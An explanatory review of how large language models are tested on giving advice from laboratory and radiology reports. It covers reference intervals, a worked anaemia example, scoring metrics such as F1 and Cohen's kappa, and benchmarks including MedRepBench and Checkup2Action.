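# Evaluating language models on open-ended advice from laboratory and radiology reports

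## Diagnostic reports, the advice they call for, and how agreement is measured

A diagnostic report is the written result of a laboratory test, scan or health check-up, as a clinician or patient receives it. Patients and doctors now give these reports to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask what the results mean and what to do next. The model's free-text reply is a consultation answer. Evaluating consultation answers means finding out how often they are right, how often they could hurt someone, and whether the scoring method is sound.

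Open-ended advice is hard to score because there is no single correct answer. Two good doctors can give the same advice in almost entirely different words, and a fluent paragraph can leave out the one step the patient needed. Many evaluations compare the model's answer with a reference answer that clinicians wrote or approved. Where that comparison goes wrong depends partly on what the diagnostic report contains and omits.

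### Laboratory reports and their flags

A laboratory report is mostly a table. Each row gives a test's name, value, unit and reference interval, with a flag if the value lies outside that interval. US federal rules in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations) require the report to identify the patient, the laboratory, the date and the test, and to give the result, with units or an interpretation where these apply. The report need not include reference intervals, but the laboratory must make them available to the person who ordered the test. The report also need not say what the patient should do. Separately, the laboratory's director must make consultation available to clients on what results mean for a specific patient. The laboratory must also immediately alert whoever ordered the test if a result points to an imminently life-threatening condition.

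As Timbrell (2024) explains in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, the reference interval is usually the middle 95% of results from a group of healthy people. One healthy person in 20 therefore falls outside it, and an abnormal result becomes more likely as more tests are done. If each of *n* independent tests has a 5% chance of falling outside its interval, the chance that all of them fall inside is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 90% for two tests and 60% for ten. Four healthy people in ten would then have at least one abnormal result on a ten-test panel. These figures are only illustrative, because tests on the same blood sample are rarely independent. A 99.9% interval would cut the ten-test figure from 40% to about 1%, but Timbrell prefers 95% because the wider interval can hide real disease unless the laboratory has established its limits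 very well.

Flags add little to this. HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health data, defines the usual codes in its *ValueSet observation-interpretation*. L and H mean only that a value lies below or above the reference range. LL and HH mean that it has passed a level at which "immediate action should be considered for patient safety". LU and HU cover values in between. HL7 calls the scheme a "rough qualitative interpretation", and a laboratory that prints only L and H gives trivial and serious deviations the same letter.

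A flag also depends on which reference interval the laboratory chose. In *Calculation of reference intervals using an indirect approach from laboratory database* (2026), researchers replaced the manufacturer's intervals with ones they had calculated from laboratory records. For the same set of women's ferritin results, the share outside the interval fell from 38.16% to 12.64%.

The absence of a flag can also mislead. Timbrell gives the example of vitamin B12. Levels tend to be higher in Black people, but most laboratories' intervals come from white populations, so a deficient Black patient can look normal. A reference interval, which describes a population, also differs from a decision limit, the value at which a guideline advises acting. *Unsupervised Descriptive Phenotyping of Cardiometabolic Laboratory Patterns from a Routine Five-Analyte Panel* (2026) reports that interval flags alone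 missed 70% of one pattern involving triglycerides and HDL cholesterol, two blood fats that doctors use to judge heart risk. It also cautions that automatic comments on such values do not take into account the patient's history, medication or symptoms.

### Radiology reports

A radiology report is prose written by a doctor who has looked at the images. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (revised 2025) suggests a standard order. The patient's details and clinical background come first. The body then covers how staff performed the examination, the findings in anatomical and radiological terms, any limitations, and comparison with earlier scans. Next, the impression gives the radiologist's conclusion, with a specific diagnosis when possible and a list of alternatives when appropriate.

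The impression comes closer to advice than anything in a laboratory table, but it is often incomplete as advice. The American College of Radiology asks radiologists to suggest follow-up or additional studies "when appropriate", to clarify or confirm the impression. A radiologist can do that by proposing another scan, without mentioning treatment or which specialist to see. The referring clinician shares the responsibility for acting on the result. For urgent findings, such as a collapsed lung, the College expects the radiologist to communicate faster than usual, for example by telephone. It has similar expectations for significant, unexpected findings that can wait for now but may worsen if nobody acts. It also recommends that patients have ready access to all their imaging reports, so a patient may well read the impression before anyone has made a plan based on it.

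### Four tasks that use the same documents

Language models can do at least four different jobs with this material, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

- **Report generation** starts from an image, such as a chest X-ray, and produces the findings and impression that a radiologist would write.
- **Extraction** starts from the finished text and pulls out its fields: the name of each test, its value and unit, or the size of a nodule.
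- **Explanation** puts the text into plain words, so that "low ferritin" becomes "your body has little iron in reserve".
- **Advice** sets out what this particular person should do next, and how soon.

An evaluator can check extraction directly against the report and can check an explanation for changes of meaning, but the correct advice is often not in the report. Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Checkup2Action*, which presents a dataset of check-up reports, that even systems that extract recommendations only locate what a clinician has already written. A model that advises has to combine the results with medical knowledge and facts about the person, and decide which of several abnormal results deserves attention first. The success of a consultation answer depends on its advice, although a good answer usually includes some explanation too.

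### An example: anaemia in a 62-year-old man

An invented case shows what is at stake. A man of 62 receives these results:

| Test | Value | Unit | Reference interval | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 104 | g/L | 130–170 | L |
| Ferritin | 8 | µg/L | 30–400 | L |

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and ferritin reflects the body's iron stores. Snook, Bhala and colleagues (2021), in *British Society of Gastroenterology guidelines for the management of iron deficiency anaemia*, cite the World Health Organization's definition of anaemia in men as a haemoglobin below 130 g/L, and take a ferritin below 15 µg/L to mean absent iron stores. The man has iron deficiency anaemia. A ferritin of 29 would carry the same L flag as his 8, but would point to low iron stores rather than absent ones. A ferritin of 40 would not be flagged, yet Snook and colleagues think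 values below 45 may justify considering a gut investigation, especially in an anaemic patient with chronic inflammation, which can raise ferritin.

The table does not show why the iron is missing. In men, and in women after the menopause, the cause is often slow bleeding in the gut. Investigation finds an underlying abnormality in about a third of these patients, and cancer in 8% to 10%. Snook and colleagues therefore recommend gastroscopy (passing a camera into the stomach) and colonoscopy (passing a camera into the large bowel) as the usual first investigations of the gut. Iron treatment should start without waiting for them, unless the colonoscopy is imminent. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) strongly recommends both examinations for men with this condition, even if they have no symptoms.

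The same results in a young woman would call for different advice. Menstrual loss, pregnancy and diet are common causes at that age, and serious gut disease is uncommon. Snook and colleagues would therefore screen her for coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten that impairs iron absorption, and investigate further only if something else were concerning.

For the man of 62, suppose that a clinician has written the reference answer below and that three models have each produced an answer.

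- **Reference answer:** "Iron deficiency anaemia. Refer for endoscopy to look for bleeding. Start iron tablets."
- **Answer A:** "Iron deficiency anaemia. No need to refer for endoscopy to look for bleeding. Start iron tablets."
- **Answer B:** "Your iron stores are empty. Ask your doctor this week about a camera test to find hidden blood loss, and begin supplements."
- **Answer C:** "Iron deficiency anaemia. Start iron tablets."

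Answer A is dangerous. It repeats every word of the reference answer but adds "no need to", which reverses the most important advice. Answer B is right, though it shares almost no vocabulary with the reference. It says "camera test" for endoscopy, "hidden blood loss" for bleeding, and "supplements" for iron. Answer C contains no false statement but omits the vital step. Its danger is easy to underrate because iron treatment brings haemoglobin back to normal in most cases, so a man who followed answer C could feel better for months while a tumour went on bleeding.

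The reference answer is only one of several that a competent doctor might give. In 2021, Snook and colleagues saw insufficient grounds for using the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which detects traces of blood in stool, to sort patients with iron deficiency anaemia by risk. A joint guideline, *British Society of Gastroenterology (BSG) and Association of Coloproctology of Great Britain* (Goddard and colleagues, 2025), recommended FIT and a coeliac blood test before referral. The BSG's *BSG Guidelines for the Management of Iron Deficiency Anaemia in Adults* page lists the 2021 guideline as reviewed in 2026 and refers readers to the newer advice on FIT.

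"Have a stool test and a coeliac blood test, then see a specialist" is therefore a valid answer in Britain today. The answer "Have a stool test, and see a specialist only if it is positive" is invalid because Goddard and colleagues want patients with a result below the threshold to have a specialist assessment too, through a route that is urgent but not reserved for suspected cancer. A grader has to know the guideline well to tell these answers apart, and a reference answer from 2021 would help little.

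### Precision, recall and two kinds of error

One way to compare an answer with a reference is to break both into items, such as medical findings or recommended actions, and count the matches. Precision is the share of the model's items that match the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's items that appear in the model's answer. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

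It is high only when both are high. In the anaemia case the reference answer contains two actions, referral for endoscopy and iron tablets. Counting answer A's "no need to refer" as an item that fails to match, a careful grader would reach these scores:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rules out endoscopy) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B (camera test and supplements) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
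| C (iron tablets only) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The order is sensible, but F1 ignores how much each action matters. Answer C has perfect precision because everything in it is correct, and it scores 0.67 even though leaving out the referral could prove fatal. An answer that referred the man but left out the iron tablets would also score 0.67, although a delay in starting iron is far less serious than a missed cancer. The best of the three would be an answer that followed the 2025 British advice, with a stool test, a coeliac test, a referral and iron. Its recall would be 1.00, but its precision would be only 0.50 because two of its four actions are absent from the reference, so its F1 would also be 0.67.

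Clinicians tend to sort mistakes by their possible effect on the patient. An error of omission leaves out an action or warning that the patient needs, as answer C does. An error of commission recommends an action that is wrong or harmful for the patient. Answer A is an example, because it steers the man away from an examination he needs. A grader could also count its missing referral as an omission, so studies have to state their rule for such cases. Omissions lower recall and errors of commission lower precision, but precision also falls when a model adds something harmless, or something useful that the reference's writer did not think of.

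### Agreement between graders

All of these scores depend on someone judging that an answer is safe, or that "camera test" matches "endoscopy", so researchers often ask two people to grade the same answers and report how closely they agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which both give the same verdict. It can make the graders look more reliable than they are when nearly all the answers fall into one category, because two people who call almost everything safe will agree most of the time whether or not they have read carefully.

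Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement to expect from chance. Suppose that two graders judge 100 consultation answers:

| | Grader 2: safe | Grader 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader 1: safe** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Grader 1: unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 answers, a raw agreement of 0.90. Each grader calls 90% of the answers safe. If they handed out those verdicts at random, both would say "safe" for 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of the answers and both would say "unsafe" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, which gives a chance agreement of 0.82. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

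kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level, so 0.44 indicates much weaker agreement than the raw figure of 90% suggests. The table shows that the graders agreed on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them called unsafe. Raw agreement comes mostly from answers that both graders considered safe, but the purpose of a safety evaluation is to find the unsafe ones.

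Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as the graders' skill. If the same two people had agreed on 45 safe and 45 unsafe answers and split on the remaining ten, five each way, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80. Comparing kappas between studies is therefore risky unless the studies also report how many answers fell into each category. A high kappa also doesn't mean the graders are right, because they can agree on a wrong grade, such as passing answer C. Researchers also calculate kappa between a computer program and a clinician to test whether an automatic score can replace the clinician's.

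## Reviews of medical benchmarks: how few ask for advice from a report, and why

To calculate precision or kappa for consultation answers, researchers must first collect diagnostic reports, ask models for advice about them and decide which answers to accept. Some reviews of language model testing in medicine have counted studies, meaning any published evaluation. Others have counted benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule that let different teams compare models. None of the counts below separates out advice on a diagnostic report, so the evidence that such tests are rare comes from related figures and the contents of individual benchmarks.

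### What the reviews counted

Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, searched PubMed and Web of Science for studies from January 2022 to February 2024 and sorted the 519 that qualified. Only 5% used data from real patient care. The others used exam questions, questions from specialists, or vignettes, which are short patient stories written by clinicians. Testing medical knowledge, for instance with licensing exam questions, was the most common task (44.5%), followed by making diagnoses (19.5%) and educating patients (17.7%). Treatment recommendations, probably the closest category to a consultation answer, made up 9.2%. GPT-4 and at least one human reviewer did most of the sorting from titles and abstracts, which often omit the exact input the model received.

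The 5% figure is now out of date. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 (40%) used simulated scenarios and 1,704 (37%) used exam-style tasks. The rise from 5% to 23% is hard to read as a trend because the two reviews used different methods and the later one also covers the earlier period. Studies on patient data are now numerous, but few have strong designs. Only 19 of the 1,048 were prospective randomised trials, and at least a quarter of all the studies had a sample size below 30.

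*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited 56 medical benchmarks, chosen from 482 candidates found by searching four databases for work from January 2018 to July 2025. Each benchmark was scored on 46 criteria. GPT-4o proposed the scores, and three researchers checked and settled them. They classed 42 of the benchmarks as clinical rather than tests of general medical knowledge, but judged that only 21 of the 56 (38%) used highly realistic scenarios.

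Two of their rules affect that figure. The team gave the lower score when documentation was vague, so some benchmarks may be better than their scores suggest. They also excluded benchmarks without public data or code, which would rule out a test built on reports that a hospital could not release. The inventory may therefore undercount benchmarks that ask for advice from a report.

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, searched four databases up to the end of August 2025 and found 39 benchmarks. They labelled 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. These labels are loose, since a set of Swedish licensing exam questions counts as practice. Their list of question sources is more informative. Fourteen of the 39 benchmarks draw wholly or partly on professional exams, or rework another benchmark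 that does. The source listed for one is "real-world medical reports", which is a broad term, and laboratory and radiology reports are not named as a source for any of them.

The share of tests that score free text is harder to estimate. Bedi and colleagues put 84.2% of studies under question answering, but that category includes both multiple-choice and open questions. *LLMEval-Med* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares its benchmark with nine earlier ones and marks three of them as containing free-form questions, though nine datasets chosen for comparison cannot represent the whole field. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* covers studies in which people graded the models' output. Its largest categories are clinical decision support (28.1%), medical education and exams (24.8%), patient education (19.6%) and medical question answering (15.0%).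 Interpreting a report may fall under several of these, so its share cannot be separated out from these figures.

### Benchmarks sorted by input and output

Medical benchmarks can be compared by what the model receives and what it has to produce. Exam questions nearly always require the model to choose between options. MedQA, perhaps the most widely used benchmark, has 61,097 questions from licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. MedMCQA has more than 194,000 questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams.

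Benchmarks now commonly test free-text advice when the input is a written case or a patient's message. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) presents CSEDB, a set of 2,069 open-ended questions across 26 hospital departments. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations with marking criteria from physicians, and NOHARM uses real written consultations between doctors. *LiveMedBench* (2026) contains 2,756 cases, each pairing a patient's account and question with a physician's advice. By contrast, *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns 1,407 published case reports into 6,605 questions with set answers.

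One recent test comes close to using laboratory reports. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave three models 100 laboratory cases with open-ended questions. Two raters, who did not know which model wrote each answer, scored the answers on diagnosis, interpretation, management and safety. But the cases were teaching vignettes, in which an author had already selected the relevant facts.

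Benchmarks that use patient records mostly test tasks other than giving advice. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 87 tasks, including extraction, classification and summarising, from 59 sources of real clinical text in nine languages. Zhang and colleagues come closer to advice with 2,996 questions, drawn from records and expert-designed scenarios, which are mostly free text and include treatment plans.

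*MLB* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of 22 datasets, includes one on interpreting diagnostic reports. Language models wrote its questions from real, anonymised clinical reports, giving each question one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones, so the model under test only has to choose an answer. MedRepBench, also built from real reports, scores models on extraction and explanation. Checkup2Action, the dataset of check-up reports from Xiang and colleagues, requires models to give the actions a person should take.

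| Input | One set answer | Extracted fields | Summary or explanation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam item | MedQA, MedMCQA | – | – | – |
| Written case or message | Wang and colleagues | – | – | HealthBench, NOHARM, CSEDB, *LiveMedBench*, Ulutaş and Pekmezci |
| Diagnostic report | He and colleagues | MedRepBench | MedRepBench | Checkup2Action |
| Patient record | Wu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, He and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |

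A dash means that none of the benchmarks discussed here fits that cell, and some benchmarks would fit more than one. The table covers only a selection, but it suggests a narrower claim of scarcity. As of late 2026, many tests ask for free-text advice and many use real patient documents, but only a few start from a real diagnostic report and ask what the person should do next.

The surveys are also consistent with a shortage of benchmarks that ask for advice from a report. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), recommendation and triage tasks use vignettes or simulated conversations as input. Methods for testing tools that patients use are also unsettled. In *Methods of Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Health Care Applications Used by Nonprofessionals*, Keuchel, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) called the existing guidance "limited and fragmented" in August 2026, when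 their own review was still being planned. However, the searches for the benchmark inventories ended in mid-2025, and companies may have private tests that no review can count.

### Which explanations have evidence behind them

None of these works asked benchmark developers why they had avoided advice on reports. The evidence can show that an obstacle exists, and sometimes how large it is, but the claim that it caused developers to avoid such advice is usually the writers' own judgment.

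Specialists' time is the best-documented obstacle. He and colleagues had 300 licensed physicians review their material, Wang and colleagues involved 239, and HealthBench drew on 262. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, say that the high cost of expert annotation has led many developers of medical models to generate training data by machine. The physician counts also cover multiple-choice questions, so the cost of writing a test can't fully explain why so few tests ask for advice from a report.

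The bigger difference is that once specialists have fixed the right option, a computer can mark any number of models, whereas free-text answers need a fresh judgment for every model. *LiveMedBench* reduces that work by generating its 16,702 marking criteria automatically and having two physicians check the quality, though any such shortcut also needs to be tested.

The second well-supported obstacle is that several answers can be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues asked ten licensed physicians to judge, yes or no, whether sampled items from four benchmarks were factually correct. The physicians passed 86% of the team's own items, 78% of those from MedJourney, 73% from MedBench and 70% from MedQA. The developers ran this comparison themselves, and a "no" could mean that either the answer key or the physician was wrong. Even so, the physicians rejected 30% of the sampled items from MedQA, which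 uses licensing-exam questions that are meant to have a single right answer. Zhang and colleagues point to real ambiguity in medicine, such as the difficulty of telling a duodenal tumour from a duodenal ulcer on a scan.

In a blog post, the medical AI researcher Qiao Jin writes that few open-ended medical benchmarks are in common use because they are so hard to score. He says manual grading takes too long, and scores based on shared wording often fail to match human judgment. There is good evidence that scoring is difficult, but his view that this explains the shortage is an informed opinion.

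Privacy law clearly constrains medical benchmarks, but no one cited here has measured how many it prevented. Chen, Yu and colleagues treat compliance with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, as a basic requirement for benchmark data. Of the 22 datasets that He and colleagues used, 17 are proprietary, including the one for report interpretation. The five public datasets cover exam questions and the extraction or standardising of terms.

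Privacy law also makes it harder to send patients' text to another company's model. It does not rule this out, since Wu and colleagues ran all 95 of their models, including ones from OpenAI and Google, in computing environments that comply with HIPAA. A team without such an environment may be unable to test outside models. Wu and colleagues also gathered 59 sources of real clinical text, so lack of access to documents cannot be the whole reason that few benchmarks ask for advice from a report.

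A report may not contain the advice that followed from it, because a doctor may have explained the result by telephone or written the plan in a note elsewhere in the record. This is plausible, since US rules do not require a laboratory report to include advice, but it remains untested, since none of these works measured how often the advice was spoken or stored elsewhere.

Existing data give this explanation some indirect support. Large collections of written advice tend to come from online consultations, where the doctor has to type it. MedDialog, for example, holds 3.4 million conversations in Chinese and 260,000 in English, and 19 of the 87 tasks that Wu and colleagues assembled use online consultation records. Such advice may need checking before it can serve as a reference answer, since Gong and colleagues describe MedDialog as having had basic cleaning but no clinical validation.

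Even when a developer has the advice that goes with a report, the report is hard to answer without the patient's history and medication. Ren and colleagues found that MedQA exam questions often lack clinically essential context, but their finding does not cover reports. Experts working with He and colleagues combined laboratory reports, notes and other records from different sources to build complex cases, which hints that a report alone may not give enough context. A developer who wants to test advice may have to do the same, which brings back the problems of privacy and cost.

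Local variation is another possible reason, though it is unknown whether it has deterred anyone from building a benchmark. It affects the right answer, as the ferritin intervals and the changing British advice on stool tests showed. Developers can print the laboratory's interval beside each value, but they still have to state whose guideline the reference answer follows.

Leakage means that test questions are in a model's training data, so the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. Chen, Yu and colleagues found that 49 of the 56 benchmarks they reviewed (88%) failed to address this risk, though that figure doesn't show how many had leaked questions. Wu and colleagues checked their own tasks and found that most did not appear to be in the models' training data.

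To limit leakage, benchmark developers can add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that marks a file for exclusion from training, or use only cases newer than the training data. Wang and colleagues use newer cases and plan to renew their case reports twice a year. Leakage reduces how long a public benchmark stays useful and gives developers a reason to keep their reports private. But it affects published exam questions just as much, so it does little to explain why exam tests are more common than advice tests.

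### The argument over exam-style tests

Exam questions avoid most of these obstacles because they contain no hospital data, come with answers, and cost almost nothing to mark. Chen, Yu and colleagues blame the gap partly on this convenience and on an "academic-first, clinical-second" outlook among developers. Their audit shows which sources developers chose but cannot establish why.

There are still serious arguments for exam-based tests. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) points out that they rely on the exam authorities for their validity, so developers need not run new studies of each question's reliability. Gong and colleagues add that clinicians already know what passing a licensing exam means, and that a standard test allows comparison between models and over time. Jin defends multiple choice as a first screen. He argues that a model that cannot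 score above 60% on MedQA should not go on to any clinical evaluation, just as a student who fails the licensing exam does not get to treat patients.

Exam-style questions are now much less useful as a screen, because the leading models passed them long ago. Gong and colleagues report accuracies of 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, and 96% on MedQA for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. Jin proposes writing harder questions, which would make it possible to rank models again but would not show whether the ranking holds in clinical practice.

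The evidence suggests that performance on medical knowledge tests carries over only partly to clinical practice. Gong and colleagues contrast scores of 84% to 90% on knowledge tests with 45% to 69% on tests of clinical practice, but the tests use different material and scoring rules, so the size of the gap can't be interpreted precisely. They also cite a closer comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written vignettes to 62.7% when models had to converse with the patient. Ren and colleagues likewise found a marked gap between exam scores and accuracy on decisions drawn from real hospital data.

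Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but they can still expose models' weaknesses when the material is realistic. All four of the patient-facing datasets that He and colleagues used, including the one on reports, are multiple choice, and the best of ten models scored only 61.3% on them. The same model scored 87.8% on extracting information from records. Newer models may well do better.

The harder objection is that the options give away part of the answer. An examiner might ask whether the 62-year-old man with iron deficiency anaemia should take iron tablets alone or also have an endoscopy. A model could pick the second option and score full marks, but if asked an open question, it might recommend iron tablets without mentioning endoscopy, as answer C did. Because the options mention endoscopy, the test cannot show whether the model would have suggested it unprompted. Multiple choice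 can detect a model's preference for a wrong action, but it is poorly suited to detecting errors of omission.

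## Benchmarks built from real laboratory and check-up reports

Several teams working from real reports have the model fill in fixed fields, such as the value of a test or the department a patient should visit. They do this so that a computer can compare the answers with a reference and people don't have to judge free text. How much these benchmarks show about a model's advice depends on which fields the teams chose.

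### MedRepBench: reading and explaining a report

In *MedRepBench*, Shang, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can read and explain images of Chinese medical reports. The team, from the technology company Baidu, randomly sampled 8,000 reports that people had uploaded to an online medical service as photographs, screenshots or PDFs. They kept 1,925 after discarding blurred, cropped, low-resolution and near-duplicate images, among others. The remaining images are probably clearer than the average upload. The team blacked out names, addresses and other identifiers, and inspected every image by hand before release.

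Software produced most of the reference labels. Optical character recognition (OCR) turned each image into text, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 sorted the text into five fields for each test: name, value, unit, reference range and whether the result was abnormal. Human annotators checked 200 reports and agreed with more than 97% of the fields. The team corrected the errors they found, but the unchecked reports may contain errors at a similar rate.

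For laboratory reports, the main score is recall, calculated separately for each field. A model earns credit for a test only if it names the test correctly, and the program then checks the other four fields. The program reads only as many items as the reference contains, so a model cannot raise its recall by listing extra tests.

From the image alone, Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick found 89% of test names and 72% of values, and gave the correct abnormality label for 76% of results. Adding the OCR text raised these figures to 97%, 87% and 87%. DeepSeek-V3, which received only text, reached 89% on abnormality labels. The models with text may have had an unfair advantage. If their text came from the same OCR system as the labels, repeating that system's mistakes would have counted as correct. The team left out GPT, Gemini and Claude to let others reproduce the tests without privacy problems. The scores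 therefore don't show what the leading models of 2026 can do.

DeepSeek-R1 also served as the LLM judge, the model that grades other models' answers. It scored each patient-facing explanation from 0 to 2. A 2 means the explanation is accurate and clearly based on the report, a 1 allows minor faults, and a 0 means it contains severe factual errors or unsupported clinical claims. Treatment advice that the report does not support also scores 0, because Shang and colleagues excluded treatment recommendations and patient history from the benchmark.

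That rule would produce odd scores for the 62-year-old man with iron deficiency anaemia. His report contains two low results and doesn't mention endoscopy, so answer B, which tells him to ask his doctor about a camera test, could score 0. An answer that only explained the two low results could score 2. A high score on MedRepBench is evidence that a model can explain a report, but not that it can advise the patient.

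Explanation turned out to be a separate skill from extraction, though the two are related. Two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, averaged about 77% recall across the five fields when they worked from images. The judge scored 26% of the smaller model's explanations at 1 or higher, against 68% for the larger model. The comparison is imperfect because the recall figures cover only laboratory reports, but the gap is wide. When the team trained another model to extract more fields, its average recall rose from 73% to 79%, and its share of acceptable explanations also rose, from 56% to 61%.

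### Why the judge's kappa of 0.82 may be too high

Shang and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human scores on 60 explanations. Three licensed reviewers or clinically trained annotators scored each explanation, and the majority score was used as the human score. The judge matched it on 53 of the 60 (88.3%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Most disagreements were by one point. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the raw agreement is roughly 78% to 94%.

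The team chose the cases by the judge's own scores, taking 20 that it had scored 0, 20 that it had scored 1 and 20 that it had scored 2. This fixes the agreement expected by chance at one third, however the humans scored:

kappa = (0.883 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.82

Real output is less balanced than the sample. The judge gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a 0 for 74% of its explanations, a 1 for 21% and a 2 for 6%. If the human scores had the same mix and raw agreement stayed at 88.3%, chance agreement would be 0.59 and kappa would fall from 0.82 to about 0.72. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose scores are more evenly spread, the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.81. Raw agreement could also rise or fall with the mix, so the balanced sample alone does not prove that 0.82 is too high.

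Replacing difficult cases is a clearer source of bias. When the three reviewers reached no consensus, the team discarded the case and drew another with the same judge score. With three possible scores, the reviewers lacked a majority only when one gave a 0, another a 1 and the third a 2. A judge is least likely to be reliable on these explanations, so removing them makes the test easier. The team does not report how many cases it replaced, which would show how much this matters.

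Shang and colleagues call the check a pilot and base their main conclusions on field recall. Their main result therefore doesn't depend on the judge's assessments, but DeepSeek-R1 still influences it because it also produced the first version of the labels.

### Checkup2Action: from a check-up report to a list of actions

Xiang and colleagues addressed the harder question of what the patient should do. Their dataset, C2A, has 2,000 health check-up reports from medical and research partners in Asia and Europe. The reports average 13 pages and may combine blood tests, heart tracings, ultrasound and CT findings. The team removed names and other direct identifiers, then looked for exact dates, rare combinations of personal details and information hidden in image files. They plan to release reconstructed versions of the reports and keep the original PDFs private.

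The model has to turn each report into a set of action cards. Each card covers one issue and gives its priority, why it matters, which department to visit and when, and suggested questions for the clinician. The team drafted the reference cards from summaries that one physician wrote and another checked. A third physician with experience of check-ups then revised the cards.

To score the issues, a program checks whether descriptions such as "low iron stores" and "reduced ferritin" mean the same thing. It uses BiomedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, to convert each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is higher when the descriptions are closer in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The program pairs each generated issue with at most one reference issue and accepts the pair if the similarity is at least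 0.8.

Problem recall is the share of reference issues that match an issue the model raised. Accuracy for priority, department and timing covers only these matched issues, and a near miss on priority earns half credit. The last column below shows how many more or fewer cards per report a model wrote than the physicians did.

| Model | Problem recall | Priority | Department | Timing | Extra cards |
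|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.527 | 0.719 | 0.844 | 0.915 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.449 | 0.712 | 0.783 | 0.730 | +1.5 |
| Gemini-3-pro-preview | 0.602 | 0.591 | 0.834 | 0.807 | +1.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.413 | 0.717 | 0.808 | 0.884 | −2.6 |
| Claude-sonnet-4.5 | 0.420 | 0.698 | 0.760 | 0.890 | −3.0 |
| Claude-haiku-4.5 | 0.246 | 0.787 | 0.791 | 0.845 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.331 | 0.650 | 0.716 | 0.732 | −1.5 |
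| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.408 | 0.574 | 0.532 | 0.662 | +2.2 |

Claude-haiku-4.5 has the best priority accuracy and the worst recall, because it wrote few cards and only the matched ones count towards accuracy. Multiplying recall by accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of reference issues a model both found and handled correctly. By this estimate, GPT-5.1 found and gave the right timing for about 48% of the issues (0.527 × 0.915) and Gemini-3-pro-preview for about 49%, although GPT-5.1 is well ahead in the timing column.

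Some of the published figures are inconsistent. GPT-5.1's precision of 0.662 and recall of 0.527 imply an F1 of 0.587, but Xiang and colleagues report 0.614. Averaging recall over reports instead of pooling all issues might explain this. Physicians wrote an average of 6.1 cards per report, so the reported shortfall of 5.9 would leave Claude-haiku-4.5 with almost none, yet it matched a quarter of the reference issues. Perhaps the team tested the models on a subset of reports with more issues. Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

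The averages also barely reflect how well a model identifies urgent findings. Only 1.9% of reference issues have high priority, or about 230 issues if all 2,000 reports contributed. Missing all of them would lower a model's recall by less than 0.02.

Xiang and colleagues also tested how the format of the report affects performance. Giving GPT-5.1 only plain OCR text lowered its recall by 0.08 compared with giving it both text and page images. Text that preserved tables, sections and abnormality flags recovered half of that loss. In MedRepBench, adding text to images also helped. A benchmark that supplies only typed-out results could not measure the benefit of combining text and images.

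Three physicians compared generated cards with the source reports for 500 patients. They judged 84% of the cards fully reasonable and effective. Another 13% were generally reasonable but differed slightly on timing, for example by recommending immediate confirmation when a few days would have been soon enough. The physicians considered the remaining 3% less appropriate.

The 84% approval rate seems hard to reconcile with the models finding only about half of the reference issues, or fewer. One possible reason is that the physicians judged whether each output's priority, department, timing and safety were appropriate, and these criteria do not explicitly include completeness. An output with four sensible cards and two missing ones might therefore still be approved. The matching program may also have rejected many issues that a physician would have accepted.

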